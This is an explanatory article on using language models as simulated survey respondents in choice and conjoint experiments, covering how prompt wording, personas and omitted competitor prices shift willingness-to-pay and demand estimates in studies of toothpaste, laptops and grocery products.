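# Prompt sensitivity and framing effects in choice experiments simulated with language models

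## How a choice experiment is run on a language model

A choice experiment is a study in which people repeatedly pick one option from a small set while the researcher varies what the options offer. A shopper who chooses a $1,200 laptop with 16 GB of memory over an otherwise identical $1,000 laptop with 8 GB shows that the extra memory is worth at least $200 to them, and a few thousand such choices let the researcher estimate its value precisely. Researchers and firms have recently asked large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues, the same kind of question and treated the answers as evidence of what people would choose. A model that answers in a person's place is called a simulated respondent.

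Simulated studies are attractive because they are fast and cheap. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, finished each of theirs within hours, whereas a survey of real customers can take weeks and cost many thousands of dollars. But the model's answers also depend on how the researcher words the question, what context surrounds it, and which facts about brands, competitors and the experiment itself the prompt includes.

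The idea came from political science and economics. In *Out of One, Many* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey, using the participant's own answers on topics such as race, age, ideology and party. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, would complete the words "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate. They called the result a "silicon sample". Its average probability of a vote for Donald Trump in 2016 was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the real respondents. The match was poor for people with no party leaning, whose simulated and real votes in 2020 agreed in only 53% of cases.

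In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) coined the name *Homo silicus* for a language model that economists could use as they use *Homo economicus*. Economists would give the model preferences and a situation, then observe what it does. In one of the paper's experiments, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and the model rates how fair the increase is. The researchers put a persona, a description of the person to simulate, before the question. A persona could be as short as "You are a socialist".

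Conjoint analysis, a choice experiment already used in marketing, could be run on a language model in the same way. It uses a statistical model to infer the value of each product attribute from many choices. Early conjoint studies asked respondents to score whole product descriptions. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), the field later moved to choices among alternatives, which are closer to what shoppers do. Brand and colleagues varied the brand of a laptop (two levels), its price (three), memory (three), storage (three) and screen size (two), which gives 108 different laptops and 5,778 possible pairs. About 300 people answered twelve pairs each. The language model was given all 5,778 pairs, since it does not get tired.

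### One prompt and its parts

The prompt is all the text the model receives. Here is one of Brand and colleagues' laptop questions, slightly condensed.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | You are a customer. An interviewer has picked you at random while you were out shopping for laptops, will go through the laptops you saw, and wants to know which one you bought. Buying nothing that day is always a possible answer. |
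| First product | Microsoft Surface Laptop, $1,400, 8 GB RAM, 256 GB storage, 13-inch screen |
| Second product | Apple MacBook Air, $1,000, 8 GB RAM, 1,000 GB storage, 15-inch screen |
| Outside option | You can also decide not to buy a laptop. |
| Question and answer instruction | Did you purchase either of the available laptops? If so, which one? |

The system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before the question. It holds the persona, which here is just "a customer". Brand and colleagues added an income, a gender or a political party to study particular groups. The outside option is the choice to buy neither product. Without it, every answer would be a purchase, and the study could estimate which laptop people prefer but not whether they would buy one.

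The last line of the prompt sets the form of the answer. Brand and colleagues accepted free text and extracted the choice from it afterwards. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, requires a single letter, A or B, so that he can read the probability of each letter. The prompt in *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) ends by asking which option the model would choose "as a random person". All three approaches are sensible, and the theory of conjoint analysis gives no basis for choosing among them because, as Mohammadi points out, choice models assume that respondents react to the attributes and are unaffected by differences between equivalent descriptions of them.

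### Probabilities, temperature and repeated draws

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is a likely next token after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. For a choice question, researchers want to know the probability that the answer names option A. For a given model, this probability depends only on the exact text of the prompt, including its punctuation and line breaks.

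To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten them. Suppose the model computes probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.69, and 2 lowers it to 0.55. At temperatures close to zero, the answer is practically always A. Brand and colleagues and Horton and colleagues both set the temperature to 1 and submitted each prompt repeatedly. The baseline conjoint studies used 50 to 300 draws per pair of products, and the snow-shovel study used 100 per combination of persona and price. The share of draws that name A estimates the probability of A. Even at temperature 1, all 100 answers were the same in about half of the snow-shovel combinations.

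Repeating a prompt tests reliability only with respect to the randomness of sampling. Suppose a model chooses an option with a true probability of 0.60 under one wording of a question. Fifty draws estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.07, and 5,000 draws with a standard error of about 0.007. If the probability is 0.45 under a second, equally reasonable wording, the researcher has to change the text to discover the difference, because repeating the first wording samples from the same distribution and only makes the estimate of 0.60 more precise.

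Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the two kinds of instability on American survey questions. Repeating the prompts alone would have missed most of it. When they ran an identical prompt twice, 1.1% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, changed, compared with 9.8% when they reversed the order of the answer options. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 2.6% and 10.8%.

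A stable estimate can still be wrong. In a second laptop study, Brand and colleagues collected almost 3.5 million answers from a language model and estimated that customers would pay $1,074.31 for a built-in projector. A random 1% of the answers gave $1,074.88. Their human respondents valued the projector at roughly a third of that.

Draws from a language model differ because tokens are selected at random. This variation need not resemble the way people differ in their tastes, so 150 draws can't be assumed to represent 150 customers. Brand and colleagues computed their standard errors as if the draws came from randomly sampled consumers, but they present this only as a rough baseline and leave standard errors off their willingness-to-pay figures.

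### From choices to willingness to pay

The usual statistical model for such data is the multinomial logit. Each product *j* gets a score, its utility, which in the simplest case depends on one attribute *x* (say, 1 for a toothpaste with fluoride and 0 for one without) and the price *p*:

V_j = a + b·x_j − c·p_j

Here *a* is the baseline appeal of buying something, *b* is the attribute's coefficient and *c* is the size of the price coefficient, which enters with a minus sign because higher prices put buyers off. The outside option has a utility of zero. With two products on offer, the probability of choosing product 1 is

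P(1) = exp(V_1) / [1 + exp(V_1) + exp(V_2)]

and the estimation consists in finding the values of *a*, *b* and *c* under which the observed choices are most probable.

Willingness to pay is the price increase that exactly offsets the gain from the attribute. Adding the attribute raises utility by *b*, and raising the price by an amount *d* lowers it by *c·d*. The two cancel when *b* = *c·d*, so

willingness to pay = d = b / c

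In a pilot study on toothpaste, Brand and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 for price in dollars. Dividing 1.647 by 0.484 gives a willingness to pay of $3.40 for fluoride.

The formula gives a meaningful willingness to pay only if the price coefficient is negative. When Brand and colleagues described the customer as earning over $150,000, the estimated coefficient was positive, as if a higher price made a laptop more attractive. Anything in the prompt that changes the model's choices can also change the estimate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to models acting as a travel assistant. The implied willingness to pay rose when the prompt contained expensive past preferences or a business persona, and fell when it contained cheap ones or a student persona. A researcher may want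 a persona to have this effect, but an accidental effect of wording would also change the coefficients, and the final dollar figure alone would not show which had occurred.

Some studies report effects in log-odds instead of dollars. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. In the logit model, the log-odds of product 1 against product 2 equal V_1 − V_2, so a coefficient is a change in log-odds. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). If buyers split evenly between two toothpastes, the log-odds are 0 and each has a probability of 0.50. Adding fluoride to one raises its log-odds to 1.647 and its probability to 0.84. The same increase in log-odds would raise a probability of 0.95 only to 0.99. Log-odds therefore keep effects comparable between close and lopsided choices, but a reader should convert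 them to probabilities before judging whether an effect matters in practice.

### What a prompt can hide

Experimenters routinely withhold information from human participants, a practice known as blinding. Gui and Toubia (2025) give two reasons for it in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. Participants who can guess what the researchers hope to see may adjust their behaviour accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A question that shows one price, as a shop shelf does, is also closer to real life than one that lists all the prices being tested.

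For simulated respondents, a "blinded" prompt can mean one that omits any of three things. The first is the experimental design. Such a prompt presents one condition, such as a price of $4, without stating that other prompts contain other prices. From here on, "blinded prompt" has this meaning, and an "unblinded prompt" states what the researcher is varying and how. The second is the brand name, which the researcher removes or replaces with an invented one while keeping the other attributes the same. "Brand masking" is a clearer term for this. Blind taste tests of Coca-Cola against Pepsi mask the brand, although participants usually do not know the hypothesis or the number of samples either. The third is information about competitors, meaning what else is on the shelf and what it costs.

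A prompt can make one of these omissions without making the others. The laptop prompt above omits the design but includes both brands and one competitor's price. Gui and Toubia's grocery prompt gives a single product and its price, with "purchase" or "not purchase" as the possible answers, so it includes the brand but omits both the design and the competition.

The reasons for blinding people may not apply to models. A person taking a survey has a home, a usual shop and a memory of last month's prices, and none of these change with the price on the screen. A simulated respondent has no circumstances outside the text, and details the prompt leaves unstated can change with the price, as Gui and Toubia found for the prices of competing products. Horton and colleagues reply that people probably also infer unstated facts from the question, which would make this an ordinary problem of generalising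 from an experiment to the world.

### How closely simulated answers match people

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues covers attitudes and values, not purchases, but its breadth makes it useful. They gave four models (the two Claude models and two open models from Meta's Llama family) the demographic profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

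On the American questions, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model did no better. On the international questions, the table predicted 38.8% correctly, while the models predicted between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to give a single answer. The models were much better at predicting overall distributions. When asked for the probability of each answer instead of one answer, they nearly reproduced the spread of opinion among Americans.

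The models exaggerated the differences between groups, which are the intermediate level and the one that matters most to a marketer. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Sonnet's answers showed the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons. The larger models showed at least as much of this stereotyping as the smaller ones in most comparisons, so increasing model size did not solve the problem within this set.

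D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, got somewhat better results with European data on attitudes toward artificial intelligence. Several of their simulated samples kept much of the real ordering of age and education groups, even where they predicted individuals badly. The two papers' results are compatible, since a sample can rank groups correctly and still overstate the differences between them. The papers also used different surveys and mostly different models. Both recommend checking the particular property that a study will rely on.

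A conjoint study depends on how choices respond to prices and attributes, which neither benchmark tests. The direct evidence comes from comparisons of simulated and human conjoint studies, and the researchers who made them have become more cautious about the results. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Brand and colleagues describe their willingness-to-pay estimates as sometimes comparable to human ones but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and recommend using simulated choices to supplement human studies.

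## Toothpaste and laptops: wording and added attributes in simulated conjoint studies

James Brand and Donald Ngwe are economists at Microsoft, and Ayelet Israeli is a marketing professor at Harvard Business School. They wrote for market researchers who want to know what a product feature is worth to customers but have no time or budget for a new survey. They ran their simulated studies in two rounds about a year apart, with different models and prompts. Between the rounds, the simulated value of fluoride in toothpaste more than doubled, while the value for human respondents stayed close to $3. Brand and colleagues print their prompts in full, so readers can see which parts of the text changed.

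### Two rounds of studies

The pilot round, in March 2023, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and covered toothpaste and deodorant. The human benchmark came from Fong, Guo and Rao (2023), who had surveyed 401 people about toothpaste and 155 about deodorant in 2020 and confirmed that their estimates matched real market outcomes. The model could not have memorised those results, because its training data ended before they appeared.

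The pilot prompt described a customer with an annual income of $70,000 who passes the toothpaste aisle and sees one tube of Colgate and one of Crest. Each tube cost $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 and came with or without fluoride, giving six versions of each brand and 36 combinations. The researchers drew 300 answers for each combination, or 10,800 in total. The slides *Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2024) report that this took 35 minutes and cost $3.

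For the main round in the spring and summer of 2024, the researchers ran five human studies of their own on Prolific, an online survey panel, and put matching questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later OpenAI model. All the studies varied brand and price as well as the attributes listed here.

| Study | Product | Other attributes | People | Product pairs in the full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Toothpaste | Fluoride; mint, cinnamon or strawberry flavour | 300 | 630 |
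| 1B | Toothpaste | As 1A, plus cucumber and pancake flavours | 302 | 1,770 |
| 2A | Laptop | Storage, memory, screen size | 302 | 5,778 |
| 2B | Laptop | As 2A, plus a built-in projector | 300 | 23,220 |
| 2C | Tablet | Storage, memory, screen size | 300 | 2,556 |

The last column follows from a full-factorial design, which includes every combination of the attribute levels. The model answered every pair 150 times in these five studies. The researchers reduced this to 50 in most later runs after finding that fewer draws gave almost the same estimates.

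People and the model answered slightly different questions. People first picked the product they preferred and then said whether they would buy it. The model answered a single question that asked first whether it had bought either product and, if so, which one.

### The value of fluoride, from $3.40 to $9.30

The pilot's coefficients imply a willingness to pay of $3.40 for fluoride (1.647 / 0.484), very close to the $3.27 that Fong, Guo and Rao found with real people.

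The deodorant result was weaker. The paper reports a willingness to pay of $0.91 for removing aluminium, compared with $1.97 among people, and describes both pilot estimates as "within 50%" of the human ones. But $0.91 is 54% below $1.97. The simple logit model that produced the $3.40 fluoride estimate does fit that description, since it gives 0.685 / 0.692 = $0.99 for deodorant, just under 50% too low. The $0.91 matches a second version of the model, in which the coefficients can differ between respondents (0.697 / 0.762). The choice of version matters little for fluoride, where the second gives $3.30. In both versions the deodorant estimate has the right sign and is about half the human value.

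In the pilot round, the researchers estimated the value of fluoride in three ways, one of which was conjoint analysis. They also asked the model directly how much more it would pay for the tube with fluoride, and got a median of $1.00 and an average of $1.20. Then they estimated how demand for Colgate, with and without fluoride, fell as its price rose next to a $4 tube of Crest. The gap between the two demand curves implied a value of $1.19. The same model thus gave values for fluoride from $1.00 to $3.40, depending on the form of the question.

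The authors judged conjoint the best of the three methods and used it from then on, partly because it is also the standard method with people. Its estimate for fluoride was the closest to the human figure. But for deodorant, the other two methods gave $1.30 (the average of the direct answers) and $1.26, both closer to the human figure of $1.97 than the conjoint estimate was.

The fluoride value then rose with each change of model or prompt.

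| Simulated study | Fluoride value | Changed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, text-davinci-003 | $3.40 | |
| Pilot design, GPT-3.5 Turbo | $4.42 | Model |
| Same, without the customer's income | $4.95 | One detail of the persona |
| Study 1A | $8.20 | Flavours, brand pairings and much of the wording |
| Study 1B | $9.30 | Two unusual flavours and a sentence announcing them |

The human values in Studies 1A and 1B were $2.60 and $2.90.

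The steps to $4.42 and $4.95 are the easiest to interpret because each changed only one thing. Removing the income raised the estimate by 12%, and the authors infer that the model's "generic" customer earns more than $70,000 a year.

The jump from $4.95 to $8.20 is much larger and much harder to explain. Brand and colleagues attribute it to two changes. They added flavours to the product descriptions, and they crossed the brands fully, so the model could now be offered two tubes of Colgate as well as one of each brand. The printed prompts also differ in other ways. The pilot prompt was a third-person story for the model to continue, and it described both tubes as "whitening". The new prompt addressed the model as "you", moved the setting into a system prompt, mentioned a survey, left out "whitening", listed the attributes as labelled fields such as "Has Fluoride", and mentioned the outside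 option twice instead of once.

Any of these changes could have moved the estimate, and the study can't separate their effects because they were all made together. Isolating the two causes that the authors propose would require four otherwise identical versions of the new prompt, with and without flavours and with and without same-brand pairs. The authors' broader point is better supported, because human respondents' fluoride value hardly changed between a conjoint study without the unusual flavours and one with them.

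It is also unclear whether the fluoride coefficient grew or the price coefficient shrank, because the paper gives the coefficients only for the pilots. Willingness to pay is the ratio of the two, so halving the price coefficient doubles it even if the fluoride coefficient stays the same. No tube in these studies cost more than $2.99, and no two tubes differed in price by more than $2. A fluoride value of $9.30 therefore extrapolates the logit formula's linear price term far beyond any choice that the simulated respondents made. The human estimates of $2.60 and $2.90 also lie outside the $2 range, but not by much.

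Study 1B shows how a new attribute can affect more than its own estimate. Its system prompt announced that some toothpastes had pancake and cucumber flavours, and human respondents read the same announcement. When neither new flavour was on offer, the model chose the outside option more often than in Study 1A. In one sample answer, it expressed a wish to try the new flavours and declined both available tubes. The simulated respondents would have paid extra for either flavour, whereas people would have paid about $7 to avoid pancake. The researchers did not run the study without the announcement, so the announcement and the flavours themselves are both possible causes of the increase in outside-option choices.

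### Small changes of wording

Brand and colleagues describe several effects of wording in an appendix that advises others on querying a model. The model was significantly more likely to choose whichever product came first. They randomised the order so that each product came first in half of the answers. This prevents the effect from favouring one brand overall, but the order still influences each answer. Other researchers have since measured order effects in controlled tests.

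Another effect concerns the final question. The researchers compared two versions, which they describe as quite similar in meaning:

- "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?"
- "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?"

The outside option came up in only a handful of answers to the "which laptop" version, but in many more answers to the "did you purchase" version. Among the answers that named a laptop, the shares of the two laptops were similar under both versions. The authors do not give the figures.

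In a logit model, a change of wording can alter the predicted number of buyers without altering willingness to pay. Suppose two laptops each have a utility of 0, the same as buying nothing, so each of the three options has a probability of one third. If a change of wording adds 3 to the baseline appeal of buying, *a*, the probability of choosing each laptop rises to 49% and the probability of buying nothing falls to 2%. The split between the laptops is still even, and willingness to pay stays the same because the attribute and price coefficients have not changed. But a forecast of how many people will buy a laptop would be badly wrong under at least one of the two wordings.

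*Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, slides from September 2023) reports a study of how demand for a Surface laptop responds to its price. When the Surface was the only laptop, the prompt used the "did you purchase" wording. When the researchers added a MacBook at $999, they also changed the wording to "which laptop, if any". Any difference in total purchases between the two versions could therefore come from the added competitor or from the new wording. The conjoint studies do not have this problem because they all use "did you purchase".

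The wording of the answer instruction also mattered. When the prompt asked for "an amount in dollars", the model gave only round dollar amounts, while asking for "dollars and cents" produced more precise amounts. The difference is trivial for a laptop, but for a toothpaste that costs $1.99, rounding to whole dollars can hide most of what the researcher wants to measure.

In their conclusion, Brand and colleagues stress how sensitive the estimates are to the wording of prompts, and add in brackets that their results were "overall robust to prompt phrasing". The appendix supports this claim for the relative shares of the laptops, which held up when the question changed, but contradicts it for the share of people who buy nothing. Testing the claim for willingness to pay would require repeating a conjoint study under several wordings with everything else fixed, and they do not report doing this.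 They did test how the estimates changed with the number of draws, but that test does not measure the effect of phrasing. The laptop study cost about $100 to run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a second wording would have cost about another $100, or less with fewer draws.

The researchers write that they wanted to demonstrate a way of using the model, and they leave prompt optimisation, the search for the prompt whose answers score best on a stated measure, for future work. They still made some prompt choices by looking at the model's answers. They preferred conjoint questions to direct ones after trying both, and they describe the "did you purchase" wording as crucial for the conjoint studies, where almost no simulated respondents chose the outside option under the other wording. Later studies have tried to make such choices systematically.

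### Adding an income to the persona

A persona should change the model's answers in the same way that the corresponding trait changes people's. To test this, Brand and colleagues repeated the laptop study with an income bracket in the system prompt and compared the results with those of human respondents in the same bracket.

| Annual income | People who bought nothing | Simulated respondents who bought nothing | Value of 1 GB of memory, people | Value of 1 GB of memory, simulated |
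|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 49% | 95% | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 50% | 34% | $26.50 | $2.50 |
| $75,000–$150,000 | 52% | 19% | $22.10 | $22.90 |
| Over $150,000 | 47% | 34% | $19.40 | $99.60 |

Income had a very large effect on laptop purchases in the simulation but almost none among real people. The simulated effect was also inconsistent, since the richest customers bought less often than those one bracket below. The $99.60 in the last row has no ordinary interpretation because this is the group with the positive price coefficient.

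Part of the gap between people and the model might arise because the question put the purchase decision first for the model and last for people. That difference could raise or lower every figure in the column, but it can't explain the range from 19% to 95% across the four groups of simulated respondents, since they all got the same question.

Other traits had similar effects. When the system prompt described the customer as Black, 65% of the simulated respondents bought nothing, compared with 21% when it described the customer as white. Among human participants, white people were more likely to buy nothing (54%, compared with 37% of Black people). Simulated Democrats valued the MacBook brand at $373 more than the Surface, and simulated Republicans valued it at $252 less. Human Democrats valued it at $113 more, and human Republicans at $42 more. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration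 in simulated answers to opinion surveys.

The model got some orderings right. The value of the MacBook brand rose with income both among people and in the simulation. But in the simulation the value of memory and storage also rose with income, which the human data do not show. This is a serious problem for a firm that wants to compare customer segments, because a correct ordering for one attribute does not mean the ordering for another will be correct.

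### Other models and training on human answers

Without a persona, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on laptop memory and storage. It ranked them as people did, and its estimates were 64% to 90% of the human values. Its estimates for the MacBook brand and screen size had the wrong sign. The authors traced the screen size result to a preference for 13-inch screens over both smaller and larger ones, which looks like a dislike of larger screens when the only options are 13 and 15 inches. For tablets, the estimates for storage, memory and screen size exceeded the human ones by 70% to 312%.

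The researchers repeated the laptop study with five more models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two Claude models from Anthropic and two Llama models from Meta. Estimates from the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were closest to the human values. The smallest Llama model's estimates were mostly too low, and the Claude models' estimates for the MacBook brand were far too high. The researchers had developed their prompts on OpenAI models, which may have helped those models. The two OpenAI models still differed widely from each other. The estimated value of a built-in projector was about $333 with GPT-4o, close to the human figure, and $1,074 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

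Brand and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Each example contained the usual prompt with two products, followed by a human respondent's choice. A study in which 300 people each answer twelve questions yields 3,600 examples.

Fine-tuning worked well within a product category. After training on the answers to Study 1A, the model's fluoride value in Study 1B fell to about the human level. The values of the cucumber and pancake flavours, which the training data did not mention, changed from positive to negative, matching the signs of the human estimates. Cucumber came within 30% of the human estimate, but pancake was still far off, at −$2.40 compared with about −$7. Training on Study 2A corrected the sign of the MacBook brand's value and brought the value of the projector, another feature absent from the training data, very close to the human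 one, but it did not correct the screen-size error.

The benefit of training the model on laptops did not carry over to tablets with the same kinds of attributes. The estimates for brand, storage and memory moved further from the human estimates, and the estimate for screen size changed to the wrong sign. One explanation the researchers offer is that the two products barely overlap, since the tablets had 4 or 8 GB of memory and the laptops had 8 to 32 GB.

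Fine-tuning also failed to recover the differences between groups of customers, even when the training examples included each person's income and gender. The model exaggerated these differences before training and almost eliminated them afterward. In the human study, women valued the MacBook brand at $249 and men valued it at −$50. The fine-tuned model's estimates were $57 for women and $45 for men. For the projector, its estimates ranged from $169 to $196 across groups, compared with $142 to $430 in the human study.

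The training examples all had the same format as the test prompts, so the results show that human data can correct the answers to one wording. It is an open question whether the correction would hold for a different wording. This matters for a firm that trains a model once and then lets several teams write their own questions.

### How the conclusion changed

Both sets of slides from the early presentations conclude that GPT can be "a powerful tool for understanding customer preferences". Israeli was more cautious in an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Marketing With Generative AI*. When asked whether the idea worked, she answered "Kind of!" and warned that a finding from one month might no longer hold the next.

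In the abstract of the October 2025 version, Brand and colleagues called the willingness-to-pay estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In April 2026, they changed this to sometimes comparable but often inaccurate. They also changed the stated aim from exploring "uses and benefits" to "uses and limitations", and limited their claim that fine-tuning works to new features within the same product category and population. The October version already contained the wrong signs for the MacBook, the screen size and the new flavours, so the new abstract is a fairer summary of results they already had.

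The older summary still circulates. In slides for a February 2026 webinar, the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2026), which published the October version, described the estimates as comparable to those of humans. As late as August 2026, *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) cited the study as showing that simulated willingness to pay agrees with humans "at 64–90% accuracy", a range that applies only to memory and storage in the laptop studies. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead cites the more cautious conclusion.

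The dollar figures are out of date because they come from models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but the underlying difficulty also appears in tests of somewhat newer models. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies from political science with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic profile and the same options to choose from. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but did poorly on its size, on differences between subgroups and on consistency from one model to another. The original studies are well known and may have been in the training data, which should have made the task easier. Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models, partly because of their cost, so the results apply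 to more affordable models, and stronger ones might do better.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can predict how purchases vary between the conditions of a brand-choice experiment. None of the models did better than a baseline that predicted the overall human purchase rate for every condition. The baseline's predictions differed from the human purchase rates by an average of 0.013 (mean absolute error), compared with 0.023 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2's predictions correlated at −0.197 with the human pattern, so they tended to be higher in the conditions where people bought less. Four other models predicted a purchase in every condition.

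## Forty grocery products: leaving out and adding competitor prices

In their conjoint studies, Brand and colleagues showed the model two products at a time, each with its price. George Gui and Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School asked about one product at a time and left competing products out of the prompt. They wanted to know how a product's price affects purchases. People buy less as a price goes up, but the simulated customers bought more over part of the price range.

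### One product at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia picked a top-selling product from Walmart's website in each of 40 categories of groceries and household goods. Regular prices ranged from $0.88 for a can of cat food to $29.99 for a pack of ham. They tested every product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%, giving 440 combinations. They queried GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 50 times for each combination at a temperature of 1, which produced 22,000 answers.

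The blinded prompt described a customer in a grocery store, gave the category, the product and its current price, and left a blank for the customer's decision.

For the human benchmark, the researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific to represent the US population and excluded nine under preregistered rules. Each person answered one question about each of the 40 products, in random order and at a randomly drawn price.

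Averaged over the products, human demand fell as the price rose, while simulated demand rose at first and fell only at higher prices. A price of zero is rare in the text that models learn from, so Gui and Toubia checked whether the zero prices caused this pattern. The pattern remained when they excluded those prices.

The human and model answers are not fully comparable, because each person saw 40 prices in a row, while the model answered each question in a separate call with no memory of the others. Somebody who has just seen free coffee and a $60 pack of ham can guess that the prices are arbitrary, but the model had no such hint. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference but do not test whether it matters. One way to test this would be to keep only each person's first answer. That would leave about 90 human answers at each price level, probably enough to tell a falling curve from an inverted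 U.

### What changes along with the price

To find out what had gone wrong, Gui and Toubia had the same model fill in facts that the purchase prompt left out. One prompt gave the current price and left a blank for what the customer had paid last time. Others left blanks for the price of a similar product from a different brand and for the number of days until the product expired. The model filled in higher numbers for all three when the product's own price was higher.

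These guesses are sensible in everyday life. If a pack of Coca-Cola is expensive, the shop is probably expensive too, and its other soft drinks will cost more. But what customers do when they come across a product at $5 can differ from what the same customers would do if the shop set the price to $5 and changed nothing else. A pricing experiment is meant to measure the second. The blinded prompt could mean either, and the ordinary text that makes up most of a model's training data contains far more prices that simply occurred than prices that an experimenter set at random.

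The result is confounding, meaning that something other than the treatment changes with it and also affects the answer. In a human experiment, random assignment prevents this because the people who see the high price are on average like those who see the low one. But a simulated customer's circumstances come from the text, and changing the price changes what the text implies about those circumstances.

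An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that the log-odds of buying a product are

1 − 2 × (own price − competitor's price)

so that only the price difference matters. The shop raises its price from $4 to $5.

| Own price | Competitor's price | Log-odds of buying | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| $5.00 | $4.00, as in a proper experiment | −1.0 | 0.27 |
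| $5.00 | $4.90, as the model might fill it in | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| $5.00 | $5.20, a more extreme guess | 1.4 | 0.80 |

If the competitor's price stays at $4, the price rise to $5 drives away most buyers. If the model fills in $4.90 for the competitor, the probability of buying barely changes, because the product is only ten cents more expensive than the competitor's. The simulated customer may be as sensitive to price differences as a real one, but the experiment has hardly changed the difference between the two products' prices.

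More generally, if the assumed competitor's price rises by *k* dollars for every dollar added to the product's own price, each dollar added changes the log-odds by −2(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.9, that is −0.2 instead of −2. A researcher who recorded only the product's own price would estimate a price coefficient a tenth of its true size. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by that coefficient, so every attribute would look ten times as valuable as it is. Brand and colleagues' prompts stated the competitor's price, which rules out this source of bias, but they did not specify past prices or the type of shop.

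The mechanism has trouble explaining why demand rises at first in this example. If the model assumes that a competitor's price rises with the product's own, the demand curve flattens, but demand goes up only if the competitor's price rises by more. The assumed expiry dates may explain the initial rise. If a very low price suggests yoghurt that goes off tomorrow, customers have a reason to avoid the cheapest offers, and demand would rise as the price returned to normal. This fits the inverted U, but Gui and Toubia do not measure how much each assumption contributed. Their evidence for the mechanism is also indirect, because the filled-in facts and the purchases came from different prompts. The model produces these assumptions when a prompt has a blank for them, but it is an inference that it also made them when the only blank was for the purchase.

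### Writing the missing facts into the prompt

An economist with ordinary sales data would deal with confounding by controlling for other variables, such as income or competitors' prices. This adjustment happens after people have done their shopping, so it can't change what they bought. In a simulation, the researcher can control for any variable by writing it into the prompt, but the model then responds to that text, so the control itself can change the answer.

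Gui and Toubia started with demographics. They used the model to generate 500 customers for each product, each with 11 characteristics such as age, income, occupation, household size and home ownership. They left the price blank so that it could not influence who the customers were. Then they tested each customer at all 11 prices. The average demand curve came closer to the human one, but the problem remained.

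The improvement is hard to attribute to demographics alone, because Gui and Toubia also changed the temperature. The original simulation drew 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. In the new one, each of the 500 personas answered at a temperature of 0, so all the variation came from differences between the personas.

Next they added a competitor for one product, a 12-pack of Coca-Cola with a regular price of $8.26. The prompt now said that a similar product from a different brand also cost $8.26. At the prices tested, all 500 simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor, and none did when it cost more. Demand was a step function that dropped from 100% at $8.26 to zero at $9.91.

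Real shoppers don't behave like this, since some ignore the other brand and others prefer Coca-Cola enough to pay more for it. Gui and Toubia attribute the step to focalism, the tendency to give a factor too much weight because the question mentions it. Stating the competitor's price kept the model from assuming a different one, but it may also have made a background fact the main consideration.

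The temperature may have made the step look sharper than it is. At a temperature of zero, a persona that is only slightly more likely to buy than not always buys. If all 500 personas had a purchase probability of 0.60 at one price and 0.40 at the next, the demand curve would drop from 100% to zero. Repeating the test at a temperature of 1 would show how strong the preference was at each price. It would also help to show human respondents the same sentence about the $8.26 competitor. People in surveys are prone to focalism too, so if their demand also dropped abruptly at $8.26, the cause would be the question more than the model.

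Gui and Toubia point out that varying the competitor's price from one customer to the next might smooth the curve. But the simulation would then describe a mixture of shops with different competitor prices, which is little use to a manager who wants to know what will happen in a shop where the competitor charges a single price.

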